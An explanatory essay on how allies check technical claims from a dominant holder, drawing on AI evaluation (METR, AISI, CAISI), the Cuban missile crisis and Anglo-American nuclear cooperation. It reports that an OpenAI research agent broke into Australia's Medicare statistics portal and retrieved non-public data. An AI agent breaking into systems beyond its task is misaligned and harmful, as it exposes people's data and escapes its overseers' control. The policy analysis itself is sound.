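# How Allied Governments Verify Information Supplied by a Dominant Technology Holder

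## What allies are told and what is withheld from them

Governments often act on technical conclusions from a friendly government, or one of its companies, without being able to check the secret evidence behind them. The best-known cases of the last century concerned nuclear weapons. Many now concern artificial intelligence, since a handful of American companies build most of the strongest AI models and keep the records of how those models behave. The receiving government can still check some claims by employing its own scientists, taking measurements from outside, spying, testing what it has bought, asking to try a model before release, or making proof a legal condition of sale. Physical and mathematical methods can also prove a fact about an object without revealing the object. All of these methods cost money or use up goodwill, and none works for every kind of claim.

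An email that OpenAI sent to an Australian government agency in September 2026 is a small example of the problem. In June, an OpenAI agent (a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps) was researching medical spending when it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August. They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

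In the email, OpenAI explained how the model had got in and said its review had found no evidence that the model had read patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency would have to wait for the evidence itself, which OpenAI offered to provide along with a briefing.

Services Australia could check part of this itself. Its penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, helped confirm the hole in the portal by 15 September. On 18 September its staff were still checking server logs for anything the model had done beyond what OpenAI described. That afternoon a submission went to the minister stating that there was currently no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The wording closely follows OpenAI's, though the agency had some findings of its own by then. The minister received the conclusion before the agency had finished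 checking it.

A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and OpenAI had searched its own records with its own tools. At a later parliamentary hearing, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day and running about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. An Australian agency probably could not repeat that search even if OpenAI handed over everything.

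OpenAI is the *dominant holder* in this case, meaning the state or company that controls a technology and most of the evidence about it. Australia is a *dependent ally*, a friendly government that needs the technology or the information and cannot produce it alone. Nearly all governments are in Australia's position with AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean ministry's count of notable AI models produced in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China and eight in South Korea. Brookings warns that a country can keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control of the systems it runs on. Allies do have some bargaining power, because American chips and data centres rely on European lithography machines and on Japanese and Korean materials and memory.

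A holder can give an ally the object itself (a weapon, a model), evidence about the object (test results, logs, blueprints, intercepted messages), or an *assessment*, which is a conclusion without the data and methods behind it. The object is the most valuable of these because the ally can run new tests on it. An ally with only evidence has to trust whoever selected it, and an ally with only an assessment has to trust the reasoning as well. *Independent verification* is a check whose result the holder cannot determine, made with evidence, instruments or experts that the holder does not control. Services Australia's reading of its own logs meets that definition, but even a frank briefing from OpenAI would not.

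### Three kinds of claim

Much of what a holder tells allies is about the holder's own technology, for example that a weapon works, a model is safe, or a component has failed. An ally could settle such a claim by testing the object itself, provided the ally chose the tests. For a reported failure, the ally would want the failed part or instructions for reproducing the fault. Without the object, the next best evidence is the raw test results together with the pass mark, though allies can easily forget to ask for the pass mark.

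METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b (METR, 2025). OpenAI planned to publish the model's trained parameters, which would let anyone retrain it. The experiments examined whether someone with bad intentions could retrain it to reach what OpenAI classes as "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack. METR's reviewers started with a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an older model, and asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. It concluded that the model stayed below "High", but outsiders could not see the thresholds it had used.

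Claims about another country, such as that it is building a bomb or that its AI models are catching up, usually rest on intercepts, satellite images and informants. Sharing that evidence can reveal how the holder got it, so the ally tends to receive a summary. AI offers an unusual exception. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has assessed GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model* from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its trained parameters are public, so any ally with enough computing power can download it and rerun the tests. However, allies can only check findings that the holder chooses to publish. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary in an August letter why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

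After an incident, the developer usually has the record of what its agent did, and the victim has the server logs. Comparing the two entry by entry would nearly settle what happened in the Medicare portal, if the agency still had complete logs twelve weeks after the event. Even careful investigators struggle to reach a firm conclusion with only one of these records. The technology news site TNW reported that researchers, without any tip-off, had found two months of apparent OpenAI agent activity on a public German wiki. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can pick a username or rent space on Azure, and TNW rightly called the attribution circumstantial. OpenAI's own records could confirm it or rule it out.

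### Why the evidence stays with the holder

Congress created a legal category for American nuclear information, *Restricted Data*, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. An American official cannot share it with a foreign colleague, however trusted, unless an agreement between their governments allows it. The 1946 Act cut off British scientists even though they had worked on the wartime bomb.

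No equivalent statute covers AI, though the US government has moved partway towards one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, examines a June 2026 executive order that gives the government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, so an ally may learn that Washington considers a model sensitive without learning what the threshold is. Marta Granados Hernández wrote in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

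Even after an ally has received intelligence, *originator control* bars it from sharing or publishing the material without the consent of the state that supplied it. British ministers relied on this principle in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. His lawyers wanted a court to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told their British counterparts about his treatment. The foreign secretary argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing with Washington. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, after an American court had already made public findings on the same treatment. The rule normally holds, and it limits the people who can look for mistakes to a few officials with clearances. It can also hide where a report came from, so two allies that each received the same information from Washington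 may mistake each other's reports for independent confirmation.

In most countries, the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. A developer that showed its training methods to a foreign official without a confidentiality agreement could weaken that protection, so even a cooperative company has a reason to ask every outside tester to sign one.

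Those contracts also shape what the public and other governments can read. METR reviewed gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI also limited the scope to recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the model was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a passage about differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The passage dealt with the thresholds for "High", the same point on which METR had failed to get an answer. METR was able to tell readers about the removal, but its earlier contracts were stricter and the oversight less formal. *Clarifying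 METR's auditing role* describes its first work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure, with no right to share its findings outside the companies.

### Checking a friend

States have long experience of verifying the claims of adversaries. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The rights were narrow, since inspectors could count covered warheads but not study their designs. But the rights were firm, and using them caused no offense because both sides had signed the treaty assuming the other might cheat.

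An ally typically gets more than an inspector does: briefings, staff exchanges, sometimes the object itself. But it seldom has a right to any of these, so it has to ask for proof as a favour. Asking reveals that the ally has doubts, and the holder can respond by sharing less next time. Services Australia was in this position on 18 September. Its security chief, Garrett McDonald, was seeking OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent, while his team was checking whether OpenAI's account was complete. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could be blunter. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as conveying "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. However, he was addressing a company about a breach it had already admitted.

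Technology holders seem to be more guarded with bodies that can punish them. The EU's AI Act gives the bloc's AI Office legal authority to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. Britain's testing body has no such authority and gets a good deal of access. Its lack of authority may be only part of the reason. It also started early and hired from the leading laboratories, which CEPA credits with building trust.

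### AISI, CAISI and the access they get

That British body is AISI, the AI Security Institute, which the UK government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not make effective policy on AI without understanding the technology better than they did. AISI tests *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 of the leading models and had shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies concerned. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which lets other governments build similar tests but does not give them AISI's results.

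The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, assessments of American and adversary systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An ally reading a CAISSI assessment of an American model is therefore reading the work of an office that also has the job of arguing against that ally's rules. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials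 to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

How much either body can learn depends on what access the developer gives it. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and examine its internal workings. A tester who has only *access through an interface* sends text to the developer's servers and gets the model's answer back. The developer can record every question, and the tester usually cannot tell whether a filter has altered the answer or which version of the model produced it. Developers save many versions during training, called *checkpoints*, and the one a tester examines may differ from the one the public later gets.

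*Safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, make the results harder to interpret. They include training the model to refuse and running separate filters over questions and answers. A model that gives no useful reply about a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may be refusing, and someone who can remove the refusals may get a very different reply. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after retraining gpt-oss-120b for this reason. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a foreign government that had thoroughly tested the public product would have learned little about how that agent would behave.

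Developers can also offer partial access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards for joint work with CAISI. Nobody has defined how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI points out, does not define the phrase.

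AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. This is a weaker legal basis than in the nuclear case, where a treaty, the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, governs what the United States and Britain may exchange. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary arrangement in August 2026 but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A British law could require a company to submit its model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not bind the US government, which in June 2026 ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

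## Why a government accepts a claim it cannot check

A minister who receives a conclusion without the evidence can still judge it by who sent it. If the sender rarely makes such claims when they are false, the minister has good reason to believe this one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much more likely the claim makes the conclusion.

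The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim correspond to a probability of 75%. To revise them, multiply by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a rival state has built a new weapon. The dominant holder then says the weapon exists. The ally estimates that the holder would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, either by mistake or because the claim is useful to the holder. The likelihood ratio is 95/40, or about 2.4, so the odds become 2.4 to 1 and the probability rises to about 70%.

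The ally now runs its own check, which true claims pass 90% of the time and false claims 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/20, or 4.5, and raises the probability from 70% to about 91%. A failure multiplies the odds by 10/80, or one eighth, and lowers the probability to about 23%.

A trusting ally and a suspicious one disagree mostly about the 40% estimate. An ally that put it at 10% would reach a probability of about 90% on the holder's word alone, almost as high as the first ally reached after a successful check. An ally that put it at 80% would barely change its view, reaching only 54%. The holder's record matters mainly because it helps the ally estimate this number.

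The calculation is also valid only if the holder has no influence over the check. If the holder picks the tests, false claims might pass 80% of the time instead of 20%. A pass would then raise the ally's confidence in the claim from 70% to only 73%.

### How much a friend's word can convey

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that takes no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. The standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), is useful here because the sender's interests partly overlap with the receiver's.

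In the simplest version, the sender knows the true state of the world, such as the danger posed by a rival's weapons programme. This danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender reports to the receiver, who chooses how strongly to respond on the same scale. The receiver wants the response to match the danger. The sender wants it to be a little stronger, by an amount *b* called the bias. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, writes the danger as θ and the response as *a*. The receiver loses (θ − *a*)² and the sender loses (θ + *b* − *a*)², so both lose much more when the response is far from the one they want than when it is close.

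Exact reports cannot remain credible in this setting. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the danger is 0.50. If the ally believed every figure it heard, the holder would report 0.55 to get the response it wanted. The ally would learn to subtract 0.05, the holder would start reporting 0.60, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that when neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the holder in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Such a coarse report can be honest because the holder could exaggerate only by naming a higher interval, and the ally would then respond more strongly than even the holder wants.

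The size of the intervals follows from what happens at the boundary between two of them. The ally, knowing only the interval, responds at its midpoint. A holder who sees a danger exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred response, *b* above the boundary, has to lie halfway between them. This works only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4*b*. With *N* intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 with something left over for the shortest interval, so the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest *N* for which

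$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

For a bias of 0.05, the differences in length between intervals take up 0.6 of the scale if there are three intervals. Four would need 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so the holder can send at most three different messages. Sharing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals makes the shortest about 0.13 long.

| The holder's report | What the danger may be | The ally's best response |
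|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A holder whose interests differ from its ally's by a twentieth of the scale (a bias of 0.05) can convey three grades of danger. With a bias of 0.01, it can convey seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can convey only one, so the ally learns nothing. The MIT notes make the same point about players with completely opposed interests.

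The intervals are also uneven. "High" covers more than half the scale because the holder would like to exaggerate in that direction, while "low" is quite precise. A company describing the risk of its own product usually has the opposite bias, because it would prefer the customer to worry less. The cuts then fall at 0.53 and 0.87, so "low risk" covers more than half the scale and an admission of serious risk covers only a small part of it. On this reasoning, Services Australia had more reason to believe OpenAI's statement that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal than its assurance about patient records. The assurance may well have been true, but OpenAI would have had a reason to give it even if it were false.

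The model assumes that the ally knows the size of the bias, that the two sides deal with each other only once, and that the holder is never wrong. Repeated dealings probably make holders more honest than the model predicts, because an ally that catches one exaggeration will discount the next warning. The model also doesn't help an ally when the holder sincerely believes something false.

### When the holder could show proof and doesn't

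Cheap talk is the extreme case in which the sender can lie without penalty. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with a family of models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started separately in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because whatever it discloses comes with proof. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), the notices in which American companies disclose major events are checkable enough to fit the no-lying assumption, but managers' earnings forecasts fit it poorly because the law protects managers if a forecast turns out wrong.

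Silence is suspicious when lying is impossible. Suppose every AI developer has a certified safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and can either publish it or say nothing. If governments assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish, so governments can safely assume that any silent developer scored zero.

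Real secrecy breaks this chain. Suppose the law bars a quarter of developers from publishing, whatever their score, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Developers with poor scores can now hide among them. In the new equilibrium, everyone who is free to publish and scores above 33 does so, and the average score of those who stay silent, whether by law or by choice, is 33. If the law barred nine developers in ten, that average would be 49, and outsiders could infer almost nothing from a developer's silence.

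A broad secrecy rule lets a holder withhold evidence whether or not it supports the holder's claim, so an ally should ask which specific rule prevents disclosure. OpenAI's refusal to show METR its thresholds for "High" capability looks hard to justify on secrecy grounds, because METR was already bound to confidentiality and no secrecy statute covered the thresholds, though OpenAI may have had commercial reasons.

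Intelligence agencies usually have a better reason to withhold evidence, which is that disclosure would expose their sources and methods. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often hold back evidence of other states breaking international rules for this reason. They also found that governments share more when an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, can keep the material confidential. This suggests that some of the reluctance is genuine, and that an ally can get more evidence by improving its ability to keep it secret, though it then cannot show that evidence to its own public.

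### What an ally risks by asking

So far the ally has been trying to work out what is true. Governments also accept claims because doubting them is expensive.

Glenn Snyder's 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes two opposing fears within alliances: abandonment, in which a partner leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which a state has to fight in its partner's quarrel. A state that depends heavily on its partner tends to worry more about abandonment, and usually responds by showing loyalty. Endorsing the partner's intelligence is an easy way to do this, while asking for the raw data makes the state look less loyal. The penalty for open disagreement can be severe, as New Zealand found when it broke with Washington over nuclear ships in the 1980s.

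An ally can also lose access to intelligence. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), James Igoe Walsh treats sharing as a trade in which both sides can cheat. The sender can invent, slant or withhold information, and the receiver can leak it. Partners that trust each other can accept these risks. Where trust is lacking, Walsh argues, a powerful state may set up a hierarchy in which it pays for a weaker partner's intelligence work and gains some control over it, which helps it detect cheating. The weaker state gets money, equipment and reports, but usually no right to inspect the stronger state's agencies in return.

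Checking also takes specialists, whom a government has to hire and train years before it knows what it will need them for. A government that already wants to act or buy is also reluctant to test a welcome claim, because the result might give it a reason to stop. This reluctance probably contributed to allied governments' belief in 2002–03 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Public acceptance is poor evidence of private belief. During the Cuban missile crisis, Canadian diplomats reported home on how other governments had received the American case. According to the University of Toronto's *October 24, 1962*, which summarises a day of these reports, Portugal backed Washington mainly because it hoped for a friendlier American policy on Angola, then a Portuguese colony. A day earlier, according to the University of Toronto's *October 23, 1962*, a senior British official had told Canada's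 representative in London that Britain would publicly support the American draft resolution at the United Nations but privately tell the Americans that it could be better. Britain also considered the legal grounds for American action "dubious".

### When accepting is the sensible choice

None of this makes acceptance irrational. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the government does.

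The ally in the earlier example is 70% sure that the rival's weapon is real after hearing the holder's claim. If ignoring a real weapon would do four times as much damage as preparing for one that does not exist, the ally should prepare whenever the probability is above 20%. A failed check would lower its estimate to 23%, so it would prepare anyway, and the check would waste money and goodwill.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the ally should act only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true, and a failed check would reverse its decision. Out of 100 claims like this one, about 30 would be false. The check would catch 24 of those but would also lead the ally to reject 7 of the 70 true ones, so it would prevent a net 17 mistakes. The check is therefore worth doing if its expense, the delay and any irritation to the holder's government together do less than about 17% of the harm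 of one mistake.

A small ally facing an urgent warning about a grave threat can be right to take its partner's word. The case for trusting the partner is much weaker when the decision is slow and hard to reverse, such as building a hospital system around a foreign company's AI model.

### The photographs of October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. By the next evening, the government's photointerpreters were sure the photographs showed launch sites for Soviet ballistic missiles. President Kennedy and his advisers spent the following week deciding what to do and told almost no allies. On 22 October, hours before he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, he sent emissaries and CIA officers to show the photographs to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Kent's *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), a classified journal article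 by one of those officers, collects the briefers' accounts, so there is unusually good evidence of how each leader reacted.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the photographs for a few seconds and told the briefer that if the president was convinced the threat was real, that was good enough for him. He had a little more to go on, because British intelligence officials visiting Washington had received a formal briefing three days earlier and could have raised doubts. But accepting the claim did not commit him to everything Washington wanted. That evening he refused to support a NATO alert, telling the alliance's supreme commander that mobilisation had sometimes caused war.

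In Paris, former secretary of state Dean Acheson told President de Gaulle that an intelligence officer was waiting outside with the evidence. Acheson later told Kent that de Gaulle had said he did not need it, since Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's eminence to misinform him. The remark does not appear in the French minutes, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962). The minutes show that, before the CIA men came in with their pictures, de Gaulle said twice that France would not object. He also said that he was receiving "a notification and not a consultation". The American decision was already final, so a French check could not have changed it.

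De Gaulle's argument gave good reason to think the Americans were not lying, because Kennedy was about to risk his reputation, and possibly a war, on a claim that the Soviet Union would try hard to discredit. It gave less reason to rule out an honest mistake, since Acheson could be sincere and the photointerpreters still wrong. Kent openly acknowledged how much everyone depended on the interpreters. A layman could pick out long cylinders and some trucks at the missile sites, but only a trained interpreter could say what they were for.

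De Gaulle examined the photographs with a magnifying glass once he had them, and admired one. But he apparently did not question a discrepancy in what the Americans told him about warheads. According to the French minutes, Acheson said that no photograph showed nuclear warheads and that the blockade was meant to keep them from arriving. Kent, who came in next, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* that he told de Gaulle the warheads were very probably in Cuba already, though he could not positively identify any. The difference was important for an ally worried about escalation, and neither record shows de Gaulle asking about it.

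Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was known for suspecting everything, and he asked the CIA's R. Jack Smith whether Smith was his real name. But he did not question the evidence, which he indicated was what one should expect of the Soviets. The other NATO members were shown less. Acheson read their representatives a statement that night, with a map of the missiles' range as the only exhibit. None of them questioned the story, though two were annoyed by a false report that an American general had put NATO forces on alert without consulting them.

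The people who had to convince others wanted proof most. Macmillan's private secretary worried about how the British public would take a strong government statement without it, and almost all the next morning's newspapers were sceptical. The American embassy released the photographs to British television and the press that evening. In Paris, Kent briefed André Fontaine of *Le Monde*, who had written that American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes. Kent admitted that neither of them had the skill to recognise the terrain as Cuban. Fontaine replied that he was prepared to believe it, because Fidel Castro had just complained in a speech about American planes over Cuba. Castro's complaint was evidence that Washington did not control, but it confirmed only that the planes had been there, not what the photographs showed.

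### The Canadian questions

Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was the hardest to persuade. He received Kennedy's emissary, Livingston Merchant, two hours before the broadcast. Merchant later described him as openly sceptical until the intelligence briefing (Merchant, in *Memorandum From Livingston T. Merchant to Secretary of State Rusk*). According to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Canadian Prime Minister Diefenbaker and Merchant, October 22*, he studied every photograph and its date, and asked whether any photographs of the missile bases predated 15 October and when the first report from someone on the ground had come in. He also pointed out that the United States was in the middle of an election campaign.

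He also asked why Kennedy had not confronted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with the evidence at their meeting on 18 October. Merchant said he had the impression that the evidence had not seemed incontrovertible until a day or two after the meeting. According to Kent's chronology, the photo interpreters were sure of the missiles three days before it. Merchant may have meant that confidence grew as more pictures came in, or he may not have known, and the Canadians had no way to find out.

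By the end of the meeting, Merchant thought Diefenbaker's doubts had gone, but he noticed that the prime minister had promised nothing. That evening, after Kennedy's broadcast, Diefenbaker told the House of Commons that an independent inspection was "the only sure way that the world can secure the facts". He suggested that the eight unaligned members of the UN's 18-nation disarmament committee carry it out on the ground in Cuba (Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *Statement of Prime Minister Following Television Broadcast by President*).

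This sounds like doubt about the photographs, and it annoyed Kennedy, but Diefenbaker may have been thinking of other people's doubts. During the briefing he had made a note about how to present proof to the UN or the Organization of American States. *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Ghent's 1979 study based partly on interviews with Canadian ministers, offers further reasons. In his letter to Diefenbaker, Kennedy had dwelt on a plan for withdrawing the missiles under UN supervision, and Canadian governments habitually turned to the UN in a crisis. Diefenbaker later said that he had hoped to prevent a "rash and hasty decision" in Washington, which suggests that, in Snyder's terms, he feared entrapment more than abandonment.

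The same fear slowed Canada's military response. Canadian air defence units belonged to NORAD, a joint command with the United States, and the American military asked for them to go on alert that night. Diefenbaker wanted his Cabinet to discuss it first, but his defence minister, Douglas Harkness, ordered the alert without telling him. The Cabinet met on 23 and 24 October without reaching a decision. Only the three ministers at Merchant's briefing had seen the photographs, and most of the others were relying on television and newspapers. Even so, Ghent found that the ministers argued chiefly about whether an alert would provoke the Soviet Union and about Washington's failure to consult. Macmillan had told Diefenbaker by telephone that Britain was not going on alert. Diefenbaker agreed to the alert on the afternoon of the 24th, after Harkness brought him new intelligence on Soviet preparations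 and news that some American forces were one step from war.

### What became of the neutral inspection

Canadian officials tried to turn the proposal into a UN resolution. Their first draft would have sent a group to Cuba both to look for offensive missiles and to inspect the American quarantine. After hearing from Canada's diplomats in Washington and New York, they removed the explicit reference to inspecting the quarantine because they feared seeming to question American policy. Brazil was ready to support a neutral commission. Egypt, one of the eight countries Diefenbaker had in mind, was not ready to do so, because a commission could let UN observers claim a right to inspect weapons anywhere. According to the University of Toronto's summary of the cables, officials in Cairo were unsure whether to believe the Americans or the Soviets, but they preferred to remain unsure rather than set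 that precedent.

On 25 October, Diefenbaker told the Commons that Canada would support the United States and called the missiles a direct and immediate menace. He no longer treated the existence of the bases as an open question, but he still wanted international inspectors, now to watch the bases being dismantled. The American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, displayed the photographs in New York the same day. Three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles and was willing to let the UN verify the withdrawal. International inspection, which had irritated Washington, was now American policy. The State Department's *Circular telegram 807, October 31* told American diplomats to press foreign governments to threaten Cuba with a break in relations if it kept the inspectors out.

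The UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, flew to Havana to ask Cuba to admit inspectors, but Castro refused to allow any outside inspection on Cuban soil. He was furious with Khrushchev for having promised it, and said the UN could inspect on the high seas instead (State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*). Diefenbaker's plan had always needed Cuba's consent, which neither Canada nor the United States could give. On 12 November, the British minister Edward Heath told the House of Commons that there was still no agreement on verification inside Cuba (Hansard (1962)). His evidence that the missiles were leaving came from the US Navy, which had been looking at the deck cargoes of Soviet ships.

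## Keeping experts who can judge the supplier

The leaders who saw the Cuban photographs had to take the interpreters' word for what the long cylinders were. A government can avoid this dependence by employing people who do the same kind of work as the holder's specialists. Britain's AISI hires engineers from the leading AI laboratories partly for this reason, and British nuclear weapons policy has relied on the same approach since the 1940s.

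Experts who do the work themselves can often check a supplier's answer with arithmetic. One kilogram of plutonium, fully split, releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms and yielded around 20,000 tons, so only about a fifth of its plutonium split. If a supplier claimed 80,000 tons from the same amount, a minister could not check the figure, but a designer would see that nearly four-fifths of the plutonium would have to split, and would ask what else was in the bomb. Designers also produce their own results, which the supplier may want badly enough to trade for.

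### How Britain earned its way back

Churchill and Roosevelt merged Britain's bomb project into the American one in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The agreement provided for a full exchange of research between people working on the same part of the project, but left the sharing of information about the large production plants to be arranged case by case. Britain's knowledge therefore depended on where its scientists worked. Those at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, learned how to design a bomb, but few British scientists saw how the Americans made plutonium.

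Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that nuclear cooperation would continue after the war, but he died the following April. When a British field marshal raised the promise that June, American officials could not find their copy. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, stopped the cooperation. Britain restarted its own programme under William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1949 the Americans offered to reserve some of their bombs for Britain if it cut the programme back, but the British government refused to depend on anyone else for such a weapon.

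Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in Operation Hurricane, off Western Australia, on 3 October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which gets much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful. Britain could now judge a fission bomb, but it had little to teach the Americans, and the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy saw no reason to share.

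Britain's first attempts at a hydrogen bomb, in the Grapple tests in the Pacific in 1957, fell short of the one-megaton goal. On 8 November a new design produced 1.8 megatons, nearly twice what its designers had predicted. Within six months the designers had both overestimated and underestimated yields, and they discovered the errors only by testing the bombs.

Congress changed the law in June 1958 to allow exchanges of weapons data with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain qualified, and it would not have done so without its tests. The tests were not the only reason for the change in the law, since Eisenhower had promised in October 1957 to ask Congress for it, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and before the successful Grapple test.

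The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Under it, each government decides for itself, after consulting the other, whether a piece of weapons information is necessary to improve the other's designs, so the agreement gives Britain no general right to American secrets.

### The meetings of August and September 1958

Officials and weapons designers from both countries met in Washington on 27 and 28 August. The Americans brought the directors of their two weapons design laboratories, and Penney led the scientists from Aldermaston, Britain's weapons laboratory. The Americans described nine designs, ranging from an artillery shell to hydrogen bombs. The British described seven, including Green Grass, a large warhead for RAF bombers. Another was a device they had exploded in the Pacific five days earlier, which was "boosted" with fusion fuel to make more of its fissile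 material split.

Some of the British designs had not yet been tested. The Americans were particularly interested in a heavier version of a three-stage device called Halliard, so William Cook, Penney's deputy, changed the test programme to include it. The test would also let the Americans check whether the design worked as the British claimed. Designers from the two countries met again at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, from 17 to 19 September, and found that each side had solved problems the other had not. John Corner, a British physicist, estimated that his colleagues had gained two years' worth of knowledge.

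Britain's own tests made American designs easier to judge. Aldermaston could calculate what an American weapon of a given shape and material ought to yield, using methods it had checked against its own test measurements. If its figure differed sharply from the American one, it knew what to ask about. It could also compare American designs with British ones. The American W28 warhead was lighter than Britain's Green Grass and used much less fissile material. A British bomb with an adapted W28 cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the version with Green Grass.

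The American Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that some British advances would benefit the United States. Macmillan noted with satisfaction in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving. But Britain lacked the resources to develop a full range of weapons, and it saved so much by copying that it soon relied on American designs. The British experts whose skill had won the country access now worked largely on weapons the Americans had designed.

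### The bargain over Skybolt

By early 1960, the British government was ready to give up Blue Streak, a land-based missile on which it had spent about £60 million. It hoped to buy Skybolt, a ballistic missile that the US Air Force was developing for its bombers. A British bomber could launch the missile up to 1,000 miles from its target, well outside Soviet air defences.

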